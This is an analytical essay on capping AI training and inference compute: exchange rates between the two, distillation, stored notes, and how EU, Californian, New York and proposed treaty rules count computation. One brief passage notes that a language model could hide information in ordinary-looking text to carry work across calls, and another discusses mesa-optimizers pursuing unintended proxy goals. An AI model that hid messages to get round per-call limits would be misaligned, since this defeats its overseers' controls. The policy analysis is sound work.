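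A system can also store the results of computation it does after deployment. Braun's chess program keeps the part of its search tree that follows from the moves played, so the next search starts with many positions already evaluated. With a limit of 800 simulations per move, the tree behind a move can therefore include results from more than 800 simulations.

Transformers can similarly reuse earlier computation. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each token that later tokens will need, and it can cache these instead of recomputing them. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token and must answer questions about a 100,000-token document. Reading the document takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, while a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens take about 2 × 10^14, not counting the extra work of consulting the cache. Under a cap of 10^15 FLOP per answer, the model could not read the document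 after the question arrives, but it could easily answer if someone had already run it on the document and saved the cache.

Overnight, it could also compare the document with others, check the calculations, and write notes that answer the questions people are likely to ask. The cap would cover only the computation used to consult those notes.

Notes also allow many short computations to add up to a long one. Suppose a task takes W steps in total, each call may take T steps, and a call spends r of them on loading and saving its notes. Then the task needs about

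> W / (T − r)

calls. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. With a cap of 10,000 steps per call, 1,000 of them for loading and saving, a program can follow the machine to the end in 5,242 calls. Between calls it only has to keep the tape in memory, along with the machine's state and the position of its head. No call exceeds the cap, yet the calls together do thousands of times as much work as the cap allows for one.

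Erasing the memory after each call does not prevent this if a later call receives the earlier output. Millidge notes that a language model could in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text for later use, though it would probably be difficult to learn this in standard training.

### Whether amortized systems are safer

Millidge argues that amortized systems are probably safer than direct optimizers. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortized system generalizes from its training data, and further training brings it closer to the patterns in those data. For example, a model trained on today's internet can't supply a real textbook from the year 2100, because the most likely text fitting that description is present-day speculation. If harmful behaviour is rare in the data, it should stay rare, and the main danger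 is that the system generalizes wrongly.

Some commenters object that a trained network may itself contain a search. Millidge considers this possible but thinks a powerful search would be hard to fit into one pass through a fixed number of layers. One commenter replies that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that the range of possible networks is very large. A 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, cited by Miłosz and colleagues, gives some evidence for the objection. It found signs that the chess engine Leela's network looks ahead to future good moves within a single pass.

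People can also build a search around a network. A program can use a language model to propose a few promising plans and predict their results, then explore the best ones further, much as AlphaGo Zero's search uses its policy. Millidge expects advanced systems to combine the two methods because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

Another commenter questions whether closeness to the training data is reassuring. The commenter argues that developers with abundant computing power would use much of it to generate more data, and that removing every dangerous example could be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer from finding dangerous plans. AlphaGo Zero supports this objection. Its policy stayed close to its training data, but those data came from its own searches, which led it to opening sequences that human players had not known. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger for systems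 that learn from existing human behaviour than for systems that learn from the results of search.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training will produce a network that searches. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and worry that it might pursue a goal different from the one its developers trained it for. Their model treats optimization as a quantity in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has B bits to spend and must prepare the network for M situations that each need a different policy. Creating a network that can do x bits of optimization at runtime uses up f(x) of the budget, and the rest goes into tuned responses, divided among the situations. The total for each situation is

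> (B − f(x)) / M + x

Runtime search becomes more worthwhile as M grows, because tuning has to cover every situation while search deals only with the one at hand. Suppose B = 1,000,000, M = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = 100x². Without runtime search, each situation gets 100 bits. The best choice is x = 50, which gives 75 bits of tuning and 50 of search, for a total of 125. If a cap cuts search from 50 bits to 10, tuning rises to 99 bits, so the total falls by only 16 bits, to 109.

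Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics computed during training over internal search. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative. Memory between calls weakens the penalty's effect because it gives the network more time to complete a search.

A network that does less internal search can still have an unintended goal. Working out at runtime what serves the developers' objective takes computation. Training can avoid that computation by building in a proxy, something that correlated with the objective in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, all the doors in the training mazes are red, so a network that learns to head for red objects does as well as one that learns to head for doors. In a maze with blue doors, it may navigate skilfully to something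 other than a door.

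## Measured exchange rates between training and inference compute

The results in chess and Go show that training can replace some of the search a program does at runtime. An exchange rate measures how much extra training this takes. To find one, researchers hold performance fixed, multiply training compute by ten, and see by what factor inference compute can fall. If P is training compute and T is inference compute per answer, systems that perform equally well often lie close to a curve of the form

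> P^r × T = constant

When r is 1, ten times as much training allows a tenth of the inference compute. When r is 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much training.

### Curves of equal performance

The formula holds only over the limited range where one kind of compute can replace the other. If we plot training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that reach a given score form an L with a rounded corner, and the range is that corner. Along the bottom of the L, more training no longer reduces the inference compute needed, if only because a model has to run at least once to give an answer. Along the side, more inference no longer makes up for less training.

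Developers cannot reach the score if runtime compute is capped below the curve's bottom arm, however long they train the model, or if training compute is capped to the left of the upright arm, however long the model runs. If a cap on one kind of compute falls within the bend, they can still reach the score by using more of the other kind. Each curve describes the methods available when it was measured, and a better method can lower the minimum runtime compute.

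### Search and training in Hex

An early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with a search tree of 64 nodes. Jones then took snapshots of the 9 × 9 agents at different stages of training, varied the size of their search trees from 1 to 512 nodes, and rated them on a scale where perfect play scores zero.

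Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, so r was about 1.2. The trade-off ended when the tree was down to a single node. At this rate, cutting test-time compute by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training compute.

Jones had thought test-time compute was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

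These exchange rates are ratios, and the absolute amounts of compute used for training and for a single inference are very different. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI give the example of GPT-3. Training it took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 10^12 times as much as one forward pass. Using ten times the training compute to save nine-tenths of the work in each pass therefore breaks even only after about 10^13 passes.

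Villalobos and Atkinson also extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search depends on how well the agents play. Among weak agents, ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search, while among strong agents, 40 times the training replaced about 13 times the search. Close to perfect play, training could no longer replace search, because larger networks could not reach that level without more search. A runtime cap therefore affected the best play most.

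### Shrinking, pruning and sampling

Villalobos and Atkinson compared search with three other techniques. Two of them move work into training: overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data, and pruning a large model. In the kind of pruning they studied, the developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of its weights to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains it again. Ten rounds leave about a tenth of the weights and take about 4.5 times the original training compute.

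Repeated sampling, in which a filter picks one of many answers, moves work the other way. This table converts their estimates of the longest useful exchange into ordinary factors:

| Technique | Factor in training compute | Factor in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 | 5 |
| Pruning | about 10 | about 10 |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 | 40 |
| Repeated sampling, answers hard to check | 10 | 28 |
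| Repeated sampling, answers easy to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from programming problems with automatic tests, and the fitted curve extends over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping.

A developer under a runtime cap needs techniques that shift work into training. For most tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that 10 to 100 times the training compute could reduce inference compute by at least a factor of ten, which corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 1. Techniques can be combined for larger savings if they work in different ways, as overtraining and search did in Hex. Overtraining and pruning probably can't be combined this way, since both make the model smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations might reduce inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

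### Smaller models, trained for longer

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between the size of a model and the amount of data. Their answer, about 20 training tokens per weight, became known as the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, after the model they trained. It minimizes training compute for a given quality but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model.

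Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. For a model with W weights, D training tokens and an expected E tokens of use over its lifetime, they minimized

> 6WD + 2WE

while holding the model's prediction error fixed. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-weight Chinchilla model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a 13.6-billion-weight model on 2.84 times as much data. This lowers total compute by 28%. Training compute goes up by 29% and the computation per token falls by 55%.

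That is a far better rate than in the table above, with r around 3. The Chinchilla ratio minimizes training compute for a given quality, and small moves away from a minimum make little difference. The first reductions in model size therefore require very little extra training compute, and later ones require more and more.

Harm de Vries had estimated that below about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size, no amount of extra data could make up for a model's smaller size. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion weights and found no such limit. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per weight, although they tested the larger ones only up to 1,000. They also found that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to weights overestimate the benefit of very long training, so the bottom arm of the L may slope towards its floor more slowly than those laws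 predict.

Developers have a reason to overtrain even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that total compute for a given performance is lowest when training uses r times as much compute as all inference. Suppose r is 1 and a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could instead use 10 units for each and give users the same quality with about a fifth of the total compute.

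A limit on inference compute per answer favours small models even more strongly, because a small model can make more attempts within it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed both the training and inference budgets and compared models by the chance that at least one attempt is correct. The budgets were 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token position for inference. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 455 million weights could make two attempts and solved 27.3% of the problems in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million weights, trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts and solved 49.9%.

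The small models also did better on the seven other tasks. But all the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the measure assumes someone can recognize a correct answer. A user who has to pick one of 27 candidate answers without a reliable test would gain less.

### The token analysis of August 2026

These studies mostly predate models that write long reasoning before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla looked for the exchange rate in published results for such models, to see whether these models weaken proposed limits on training compute. The scores and token counts came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and many of the training-compute estimates came from Epoch AI. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long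 documents.

For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Each curve shows one level of training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, with two levels for every factor of ten.

To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. If a run goes through the benchmark's 198 questions once, that is roughly 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. On the long-document test, models trained with ten times the compute needed about a tenth as many tokens.

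A comparison in tokens leaves out the extra computation that a larger model needs for each token. If both groups of models followed the Chinchilla ratio, those with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times as many weights. They would then save a factor of 4.5 in FLOP, compared with 14 in tokens, and r would be about 0.7, within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

The rate also varies by task. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b's score rose 5.15 times as much as that of the smaller, less heavily trained gpt-oss-20b for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra training matters most on hard tasks and that the smaller model can catch up on easier ones by generating more tokens. The exact ratios are uncertain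 because each model's rate of improvement is based on only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the average of the top scores levelled off as the number of tokens grew. But such averages have several weaknesses:

- Each band contains different models, so the line does not show what happens when one model writes more.
- A band with many runs has a better top ten than a band with few, even if the models are equally good.
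- Scores can't exceed 100%, so a curve flattens as models master the test, however useful further tokens might be on harder questions.
- Models with more training compute often differ in other ways too, such as better data and methods. Some of the 14-fold difference may therefore have nothing to do with compute.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, that training compute is an estimate for most closed models, and that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling.

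### Do the curves really level off?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided most of these problems by testing the same models with different token limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. They counted scores as having levelled off if ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point.

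By that standard, many curves had not levelled off. All six models tested on TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks, were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right, which is more help than most real users could give.

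Part of the disagreement arises because diminishing returns can be measured per token or per doubling of tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B at different token limits. Each extra 500 tokens added 3.2 percentage points between 500 and 2,000 tokens, but 0.9 points between 4,000 and 6,000. Doubling the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 added 8.7 points, more than the average of the previous two doublings. Returns per token can fall steadily while returns per doubling do not, so a developer who can double the limit again has not reached a plateau.

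Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on attempts that receive a reward, may have a much worse exchange rate than other training. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much of this training to match the benefit of 100 times the inference compute, so r is about 0.5. According to Ord, this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. If so, a runtime cap would block much of the benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

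### Performance at a fixed inference budget

Under a runtime cap, the exchange rate matters less than how the score at the cap changes as training improves. The evaluation organization METR (2026) calls this measure "score at fixed expenditure". METR considers it less useful for judging a model whose score keeps rising at high budgets, but it is the relevant measure when runtime is capped.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures progress on hacking tasks at fixed inference budgets. For each model, it estimates how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Even with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

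Results on the other benchmarks are mostly similar. Ruiloba Portilla's curves shift upwards from one half-year to the next, so newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks where they made this comparison. On four of the six, the newer models also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

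Fixed hardware is another kind of limit. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier.

Price data cover more models than these tests do, but prices reflect other changes as well as saved computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

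The estimate of computation saved first used only models with public weights. Many companies can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score from these models fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. Hardware costs for a given amount of computation fell by 30% a year, and adjusting for this leaves a factor of 3.2 per year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8).

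This is the best available estimate of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score falls, but it may be too high because a company can also charge less by keeping its chips busier, without reducing the computation per answer. The estimate also includes gains from distillation and better training data, which belong in it here because a runtime cap does not restrict them.

Estimates from raw prices are much larger and less stable. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, fell by a factor of 73 per year in the median trend. Weighting the trends by their precision gave a factor of 32,000 per year, largely because of one very expensive early reasoning model. Without the trend that model affected, the weighted figure was 27. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes such large declines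 partly to hardware and pricing, and partly to developers using more training compute to make inference cheaper.

Models are increasingly overtrained. Ruiloba Portilla found that their size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute falls to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, halving every 15 months.

A fixed budget holds models back on some tests. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a GPQA Diamond run constant, progress was about half as fast as without the limit, and among the cheapest models it had nearly stopped. On AIME the budget hardly mattered. A run costing $0.10 matched the score that had cost $1.00 three months earlier. The researchers suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the cost of inference. This explanation fits poorly with Ord's view that such training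 helps mainly through longer outputs.

### A cap two years later

Suppose that in December 2026 the best models need 10^16 FLOP per answer to reach some worrying score, and a regulator caps every answer at 10^15 FLOP. The example makes four assumptions:

- The cap counts operations, so cheaper hardware does not help.
- Nothing limits training compute or the size of the model.
- The computation needed for the score keeps falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for GPQA Diamond.
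- The score is far enough above the bottom arm of its L for this to continue.

If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a cap set a factor of F below today's requirement keeps the score out of reach for log F / log g years. Here F is 10:

| Yearly factor g | FLOP per answer after two years | Years until the score fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (low end) | 4.2 × 10^15 | 5.3 |
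| 3.22 (central estimate) | 9.6 × 10^14 | 2.0 |
| 6.75 (high end) | 2.2 × 10^14 | 1.2 |

On the central estimate, a model released in December 2028 reaches the score just within the cap. If the regulator had capped the price of an answer instead, hardware improvements would also count, and a model would reach the score within the cap after about a year and a half.

The price-based estimate of 10 is roughly consistent with the exchange rates. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, or 25 over two years. With r between 0.5 and 1, that saves a factor of 5 to 25 in inference compute. Multiplying the two savings would count the effect of overtraining twice, because the fall in prices already includes it.

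The third assumption matters most. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and by only 1.7 for the lowest. Adjusted for hardware but not for competition, the faster rate would offset a tenfold cap in about nine months and the slower rate in about thirteen years. A regulator would probably care about the highest scores, where the faster rate applies.

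AISI's hacking results allow a similar calculation in tokens. Today's best models can handle tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the length at the smaller budget keeps doubling every 4.7 months, models will reach 14 hours with 2.5 million tokens in about 13 months, so a cap at one-twentieth of the tokens would delay this ability by only that long. By then, uncapped models would probably lead capped ones by more than they do now, since newer models have gained more from large budgets than older ones.

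That trend may have a lower limit. AISI found that the number of tokens a task takes grows almost in proportion to the time a person needs, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and reaches millions for an hour-long task. An agent has to read files, run programs and respond to the results, and it can't do all of this in advance. AISI notes that the limit could change as models improve, especially where they can compress the work.

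## Which computation a cap has to count

The case for a runtime cap looks like a simple deduction:

1. Finding a certain result, such as the key to an encrypted connection, takes more than T steps.
2. The system may take at most T steps to produce an answer.
3. All the steps that go into finding a result take place while the system is producing its answer.
4. Therefore the system cannot output the result, except by a lucky guess.

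The conclusion follows from the premises, and the cap guarantees premise 2. But premise 3 is false, because someone may have carried out most of the steps before the question arrived.

A defender of the cap could try to save premise 3 by defining "finding" as the work that remains once the system has its store. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, since a good store can leave very little work. No single meaning of "finding" makes both premises true, so the argument is persuasive only if the word means starting from scratch in premise 1 and starting from the store in premise 3.

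Premise 1 is also hard to establish. Usually we only know that the best known method takes more than T steps, and someone may find a faster one, as OpenAI did for 3-SAT in October 2026. That problem affects every cap on computation, whereas premise 3 fails only when a cap counts too little computation, so the obvious fix is to count more.

### Capping inference

Suppose a regulator in 2015 had tried to protect connections that used a 512-bit prime by limiting codebreakers to one core-hour of computation per connection. The Logjam researchers' system would have obeyed the cap and still read the connections. The cap would have looked safe because an attack from scratch took about 89,000 core-hours. But the researchers needed a median of only 0.7 core-hours per connection, because they had done the rest of the work once for each prime and stored the results.

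An inference cap does guarantee that the system does at most T steps of new work on each question. This puts a result out of reach if earlier work can't help much, which requires three things:

- The question is fresh, meaning that someone picks it at random after the store is complete, as with a long salt.
- The problem has no structure that a clever method could exploit.
- The store is limited.

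Under these conditions, the chance of inverting a function with N possible inputs is at most about ST/N. For a well-studied cipher with a random key, it is reasonable to assume the conditions hold, although nobody can prove the second one.

The tasks people worry about AI doing rarely meet those conditions. Programmers make similar mistakes across different programs, and the same tricks work on many people. A system that has learned from earlier cases therefore has a head start on a new one and may solve it within T steps.

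### Capping training

A cap on training does not limit the strength a program gains from search at runtime. If a regulator had wanted to keep Go programs weaker than AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739, and had set the cap by testing networks without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network would have passed with a rating of 3,055. The same network reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A training cap would not cover the program that generated the seven-piece chess tables at all, because it involved no training.

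In theory, a training cap alone excludes no result that a computer could find and check, because a system with unlimited time and memory can try every possibility. In practice, the cap means that results take more computation at runtime. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that if a model needs a hundred times as much inference compute to reach some level of ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of it. This makes mass use harder, but it offers little protection if one use is enough to do harm. Ord notes that someone could multiply inference by 100,000 for a small number of important tasks.

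A training cap also limits the size of the store. For a dense network at the Chinchilla ratio, a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows about 91 billion weights and 1.8 trillion tokens. Under the same cap, a developer can train more weights only by using less data. The limit is looser for mixture-of-experts models, since each training token uses only some of their weights.

### Capping both

A chess program that looks up its moves in the seven-piece tables would comply with almost any combination of caps on training and inference, because it has no training and makes only a few lookups per legal move. Building the tables took about 10^19 processor cycles, but that work was neither training nor inference, so a regulator who counts only those two would leave it out and treat the tables as data.

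Training data can pass the results of earlier computation to a language model in the same way. Suppose a developer has a large model, the teacher, that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^12 FLOP to write a token. The teacher writes 2 trillion tokens of solutions to difficult problems, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer uses an automatic check to keep the best tenth. The developer then trains a student with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including the selected solutions. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and running it takes a tenth as much computation per token as running the teacher.

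A training cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow the student, and so would an inference cap too low for the teacher. Yet some of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training run, which is 100 times the size of its own. We can't say how much, because a student this small can't store everything its teacher knows, and it may also learn general methods from the solutions.

A system can also get around the caps by saving notes from one call and using them in later ones. If training is capped at C steps and each answer at T, the computation behind the Qth answer can then reach C + QT steps instead of C + T. With C = 10^24 and T = 10^15, a billion answers can involve as much computation as training did. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would give that many answers in a day.

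A regulator can close these gaps by restricting data and memory. If the training data contain no machine-generated work, and the system starts each answer without access to anything it wrote before, then at most C + T steps of machine computation contribute to any answer. But these restrictions would also ban ordinary features like conversation histories and saved files.

### Capping the whole history

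The strictest cap counts every computation that contributed to an answer, whoever did it and for whatever purpose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such a count in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building superhuman general AI. His count includes all digital computations whose results could have changed an output, including running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on backwards. The chain stops where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". Within this chain, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

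This count covers all the systems described so far. For the student, it includes its teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP; for notes, the calls that produced them; and for a move from the chess tables, the analysis used to build the tables. The count for every answer includes all of the training computation. Spreading the training over a billion users lowers each answer's share of it but doesn't change the count.

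A cap of H steps on the whole history nearly restores the original guarantee. The system can't output anything that takes more than H steps of machine computation to find, unless people did part of the work or the system was lucky. But H has to be at least as large as the training run of any model the regulator wants to allow. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP are legal, this cap can't exclude a result that takes 10^20 FLOP to find.

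A count of machine computation still leaves out human work. In 1624 Henry Briggs published the logarithms of 30,000 numbers to 14 decimal places, all calculated by hand. A program that contains Briggs's table can instantly give answers that took years to work out, even though almost no machine computation went into it. A language model draws on far more human work, through the proofs, designs and programs in its training data.

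A cap on FLOP that included human thought would have no definite value. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. A thousand people thinking for thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds each, would then do 10^27 operations. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody could say how much thought went into a textbook.

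Leaving human thought out of the count creates a loophole, because the definition does not specify what makes a change significant. A company could pay people to rewrite a sentence or two in each machine-written solution and argue that the count starts again from zero. The rules also leave out the training of models that are discarded on human judgment, so if a developer trains 100 models and someone picks the best, only that model's training counts. The choice conveys less than seven bits of information, but a few bits can take an enormous amount of work to find, as with the 24-byte string for attacking AES.

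Auditing would be difficult even if everyone were honest. Language models now write much of the text on the web, usually with no record of which model wrote it. The definition, read literally, also covers the software that engineers used to design the chips. Aguirre's approximations avoid most of these problems. For a single network trained on human-created data, for example, the total is the training compute that developers already report.

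Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* suggests starting with quarterly good-faith estimates of computation and eventually attaching a cryptographically verified total to each output. These records would make it much easier to trace new data, but nobody can add them to text that is already online.

### What the laws count

The main laws do not cap computation at all. They use training compute to decide which models and developers have extra duties.

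The European Union classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The FLOP total includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. It excludes computation the finished model does for its users.

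In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to calculate the total. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines make several exceptions:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's weights | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including data it later discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
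| Training other models whose weights become part of the new one | Training the teacher in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that help only because people learn from them |

The computation used to train a teacher model therefore counts if the developer merges the teacher's weights into the new model, but if the new model is instead trained on text the teacher generated, only the computation used to generate that text counts. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

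*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for even the rule for private data to be removed. It argued that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training data in full, and that developers can't isolate the computation behind the parts that do. The guidelines avoid this problem by counting everything the developer generated. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count. The total also only has to be accurate to within 30%.

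The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. The definition does not mention inference, synthetic data or distillation.

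New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but an amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier draft from the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

Here is how the different rules would count the student from the earlier example:

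| Rule | What it adds up | Total for the student |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The student's own training | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU guidelines, if the solutions are public | The student's own training | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU guidelines, if the solutions are private | The student's training and the writing of all the solutions | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Aguirre's definition | All of this and the teacher's training | About 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

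The student stays below the thresholds in all three laws, but Aguirre's definition gives a total about 60 times higher than the strictest legal count. The EU rules also give the developer an odd incentive to put the solutions online, because doing so reduces the total by two-fifths.

The EU can correct such cases because the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it doesn't belong in the category. Both routes require someone to look at each model, so they work only if the Commission finds out about the student model.

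California has less room to correct its definition. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors responded to objections by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Two proposals for hard limits

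The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed that countries agree not to develop superintelligence before there is a safe way to do it. Ruiloba Portilla lists its three thresholds:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited.
- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need a declaration, approval and oversight.
- Post-training runs, which refine an already trained model, are prohibited above 10^23 FLOP.

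All three apply to training. The first would rule out both the teacher and the student in the example. But a smaller student could still be legal, and it could learn from solutions written by a large model trained before the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement would have to restrict the use of such models' outputs as well as new training.

Aguirre's proposal limits both training and running, but the essay states the first limit in two ways. The chapter on preventing AGI allows at most 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any output, while the appendix with the example implementation applies the same figure to training. A model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have 10^26 FLOP left for each answer under the chapter's version, but could work on one question indefinitely under the appendix's version.

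The second limit is 10^20 FLOP per second for a running system. The essay estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide 10^18 FLOP per second, so the limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. It restricts how fast a system can compute, but it is not a runtime cap in the sense of a maximum amount of computation per answer. At full speed, a system could do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day and reach 10^27 in about 116 days. The limit would give people more time to notice what a system is doing, which fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway increase in the system's abilities.

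MIRI's agreement limits training computation to a thousandth of what Aguirre's proposal permits, so that even heavy use of inference might not make the permitted models dangerous. Aguirre's proposal also relies on limits on the computation used to run models.

Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a "very imperfect" measure of capability and that a fixed limit will gradually become less useful. Keep the Future Human cites a study that found that the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 per year. If the most capable systems improve at the same rate, a limit of 10^27 FLOP will in five years allow capabilities that would take about 10^29 FLOP today. Aguirre therefore proposes that an international agency be able to lower the limit, and that separate rules on liability and safety cover dangerous systems below it.

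### Does long inference make training thresholds useless?

Ord first raised this concern in February 2025 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He suggests a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as increasing the compute for pre-training, the main phase of training, by 0.7 orders of magnitude. With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or roughly 10^27. A model well below every legal threshold could then match one above them all. Ord concluded that this "threatens to break" the whole approach.

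The October version of the argument keeps the example, but Ord now says that thresholds need not be abandoned. Heavily trained models also benefit from long inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. The gains from current methods of using more inference also tend to level off.

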